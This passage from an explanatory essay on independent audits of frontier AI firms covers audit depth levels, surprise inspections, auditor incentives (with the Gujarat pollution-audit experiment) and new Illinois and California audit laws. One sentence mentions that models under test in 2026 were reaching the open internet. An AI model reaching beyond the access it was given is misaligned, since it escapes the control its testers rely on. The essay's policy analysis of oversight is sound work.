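At level 1, auditors examine a single system. They query several versions of it, switch its safety filters on and off, read a few internal documents and interview key staff. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between the firm's policies and its documents. But they largely rely on the firm's own statements for everything else, so they can't detect undisclosed systems or deliberate concealment. Some recent evaluations of frontier models were at this level.

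Level 2 adds partial access to the models' internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use and past incidents, and interviews across several departments. Auditors rerun some of the firm's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can expose careless work and selective reporting of good results, but they still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that the firm isn't actively deceiving them.

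At level 3, auditors have full access to every model and may investigate anything that concerns them. They stay for years, follow major decisions as the firm makes them, and monitor models and computing use automatically. Someone other than the firm must pay them. Brundage and colleagues expect these audits to reveal most concealment, including large secret training runs. A firm could still deceive the auditors by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

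Level 4 is for cases where auditors must assume that the firm will use great resources to cheat. Several teams would work independently, make unannounced inspections, test samples of hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues have arms control in mind, and suggest that such audits could verify compliance with an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Even these audits might miss an entirely new method of evasion.

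The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading firms. Neither is likely to catch a firm that lies skillfully. In terms of the running example, the detection rate for hidden flaws would be close to zero, and no fine would deter the firms that have them. Levels 1 and 2 are better suited to finding carelessness and dangers the firm has overlooked. A level 2 auditor reading samples of OpenAI's logs in June 2026 might have noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet.

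A shortage of skilled people is probably a bigger obstacle to higher levels than money. A $5 million annual audit would cost 1 percent of revenue for a firm at the $500 million threshold above which the Illinois law requires audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people outside the firms work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that do such evaluations and would gain from more demand for them, although the paper includes a frank account of what today's audits cannot do.

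### Timing, surprise and who sees the results

The later an audit finds a danger, the less harm it can prevent. If the firm already uses the model internally, an audit done only at release may come too late.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review the firm's management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine major training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and continuously monitor how models behave in use. A certificate would name the version and settings it covers and lapse when they changed significantly.

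A firm that knows the date of an audit can tidy its records or postpone a risky experiment, so a regulator that announces its audit rate should still keep the dates secret. However, deep access is hard to arrange without warning, since somebody has to create accounts, agree on confidentiality and explain the systems. Auditors with standing access to the logs avoid this conflict because they can pick a day at random and read what happened without asking anyone.

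Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the firm's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. They also expect firms to be able to fix problems before the results come out. This makes systems safer, but it weakens deterrence if the firm then faces no penalty. A regulator that sees only the final report can't tell a firm that had nothing to fix from one that hid a danger until the auditors found it. The regulator therefore needs to see the original findings as well as the repairs.

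### Whether the auditor reports what it finds

Auditors have their own interests and may not report every danger they find. If an auditor finds 40 percent of dangers but reports only half of those, the effective detection rate is 20 percent, and the smallest fine that deters lying rises from 15 to 40.

The deterrence condition for firms also applies to auditors. Suppose an auditor would lose future business worth 3 by reporting a danger, and somebody rechecks one audit in five. If a recheck always reveals a suppressed finding, the auditor must stand to lose at least 3 / 0.2 = 15 from exposure to be deterred from suppressing it. An auditor that nobody rechecks lacks this reason to be honest, although it may be honest anyway.

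The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where the experiment on inspectors' discretion also took place. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to submit yearly pollution audits. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers and the state regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent staff repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

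Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, although 59 percent actually did. Many false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors weren't simply measuring badly. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants with the new audits also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

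This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect both what they report and how firms behave. But every plant in the treatment group got all the changes at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed.

The result also does not automatically apply to AI. An engineer can repeat a smoke measurement the next day with the same kind of instrument, but two teams may honestly disagree about whether an AI system is dangerous. Rechecks would work best for findings that auditors can reproduce, such as the result of a recorded test. With so few qualified auditors, random assignment would mean choosing among a handful of organizations, some of which lack the right expertise. A regulator could still choose randomly among those that have it.

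### Paying auditors for what they find

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows why paying auditors for each danger they catch can fail. In its model, governments license private regulators to oversee AI firms, much as auditors would. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good methods. The firms see this decision and then decide whether to develop their systems safely.

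In the paper's main example, a good auditor spends 1 more than a poor one and catches an unsafe firm 60 percent of the time, while a poor one never does. Suppose firms act safely only when they face a good auditor.

| Payment by the government | Good auditor's profit | Poor auditor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 for each unsafe firm caught | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 for each firm, unless the auditor misses unsafe behavior | 0.2 | 0 |

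With the bounty, a good auditor earns nothing because its firms behave safely, leaving nobody to catch. Auditors therefore don't invest, and firms become unsafe again. The second scheme, which Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, pays a good auditor for deterring unsafe behavior, and any payment above 1 makes the investment worthwhile. But if firms would be unsafe whatever the auditor did, a payment of 1.2 would leave a good auditor with a loss. In the paper's simulations, some auditors don't improve even when the scheme should reward them for it.

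In the running example, letting the agency keep the fines it collected reduced lying, but firms couldn't see in advance whether an audit would expose them. In *Both Eyes Open*, firms see how good the auditor is and adjust to it. Bounties therefore work better when firms can't judge an auditor's quality. That may be hard to arrange in AI, where a few well-known organizations do most of the auditing and firms help them set up their tests.

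Vigilant incentives also require the government to find out what auditors have missed, and Bova and colleagues accept that it would need a strong monitoring capacity of its own to do so. If a missed danger leads to a disaster only once in ten years, a poor auditor may collect its fee for a long time. In Gujarat, repeated measurements were enough to show whether an auditor had been right, so the accuracy bonus did not depend on waiting for a disaster. It also rewarded auditors as much for accurately reporting a clean plant as for accurately reporting a dirty one.

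### The case for audits that firms pay for

Most proposals still let the firm choose and pay its auditor, for several reasons. The firms that create the risk cover the cost, so the regulator doesn't need a larger budget. Firms may share more with an auditor they trust to keep their trade secrets, and they already show confidential material to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers under contract. Competition for clients could encourage auditors to develop better methods, and auditors have a reason to stay credible because reports that nobody believes are hard to sell.

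These arguments for letting firms choose their auditors are weaker than they look. A levy on all frontier firms would also make them pay for audits, without letting them choose the auditor. An auditor assigned by the regulator can be bound by the same confidentiality contract, and a law can require the firm to cooperate. Competition among auditors gives firms the quality they want, and a firm with something to hide wants a lenient auditor. Reputation disciplines auditors only if their mistakes are discovered, and in Gujarat it took an experiment to reveal them.

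Brundage and colleagues are also wary of firms paying their own auditors. They point out that banning pay tied to audit results isn't enough, because an auditor may still worry about losing the next contract or access to future models. In other fields, an auditor may count as dependent on a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier AI firms would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15 percent, which is a lot for such a small industry.

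Brundage and colleagues list several possible payers for audits, including insurers, business customers and a fund that the regulator administers. Insurers would want accurate estimates of risk because they pay for the losses. But an insurer cares only about losses that its policy covers, so it has little reason to pay for detecting a disaster that would far exceed the policy's limit. Brundage and colleagues don't endorse any one funding model, because there is little evidence about which works best.

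### Audit laws and the White House accord

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement begins in 2028. Neither California nor New York required independent audits when Illinois passed its law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

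California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to set out by 2028 how AI auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". According to its digest, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of compliance with state law.

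The White House accord of the same month is voluntary. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Guaranteed access | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The firm; pay can't depend on the result | All materials "reasonably necessary" | A redacted report is published; the state may sue over a violation |
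| California SB 813 | The firm, if it wants an audit; pay can't depend on the result | None | No set consequence; a court may take the audit into account |
| California AB 1405 | The digest gives no rule on choice or payment, but the auditor must be registered | None in the digest | The digest sets penalties for the auditor's misconduct, not for the firm |
| White House accord | Left to the firm, since the accord has no legal force | None that a court could enforce | No legal penalty |

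The Illinois auditor checks whether the firm has met its duties under the main section of the law, which include following its own safety framework. A firm with a weak framework can therefore pass. The auditor must also assess the firm's internal controls and sign the results. The required audit does not cover the separate duty to report serious incidents. The law guarantees access to materials, including unredacted versions of what the firm has published, but does not mention interviews or a right to test a model, so a firm and its auditor could disagree about whether a model counts as "materials".

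The regulator may not see the full findings either. The firm must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the redacted report to the state. Officials can ask for the auditor's report, but the law still allows redactions to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. The auditor may recommend improvements, but the firm has no duty to adopt them.

The Illinois law doesn't let officials block a system after a bad audit, so a firm that violates its framework can keep what it gained. In the running example, an audit of every claim with a detection rate of 0.4 would then need a fine of 25 instead of 15. Suppose a firm saves $20 million by skipping a safeguard that its own framework requires. With the same detection rate and a fine of $3 million, it expects to pay $1.2 million. The violation stops being profitable only if exposure would also cost the firm at least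 $47 million in lost customers, staff or investment. Publishing the report may therefore deter firms more than the fine does.

SB 813 works through the courts instead. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's having met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives firms some reason to have an audit, but they may look for the least demanding auditor who qualifies. The state can respond by suspending or ending that auditor's designation. The auditor's yearly report to the state covers its methods and funding, but not what it found at each firm.

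The Illinois and California laws have complementary gaps. Illinois will require audits but keeps no list of approved auditors, relying instead on a general competence requirement and a ban on financial interests between the firm and the auditor. California will register and designate auditors but doesn't require frontier firms to hire them. A firm could meet Illinois's requirement by hiring an auditor that California has designated, but it doesn't have to.

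Illinois could change who chooses the auditor without a new source of money. From January 2027, its agency will charge large frontier developers a fee to cover the cost of administering the law. If legislators let the agency assign auditors by lot and pay them from such fees, Illinois would adopt two of the changes tested in the Gujarat experiment. It would still need someone to recheck the auditors' work.
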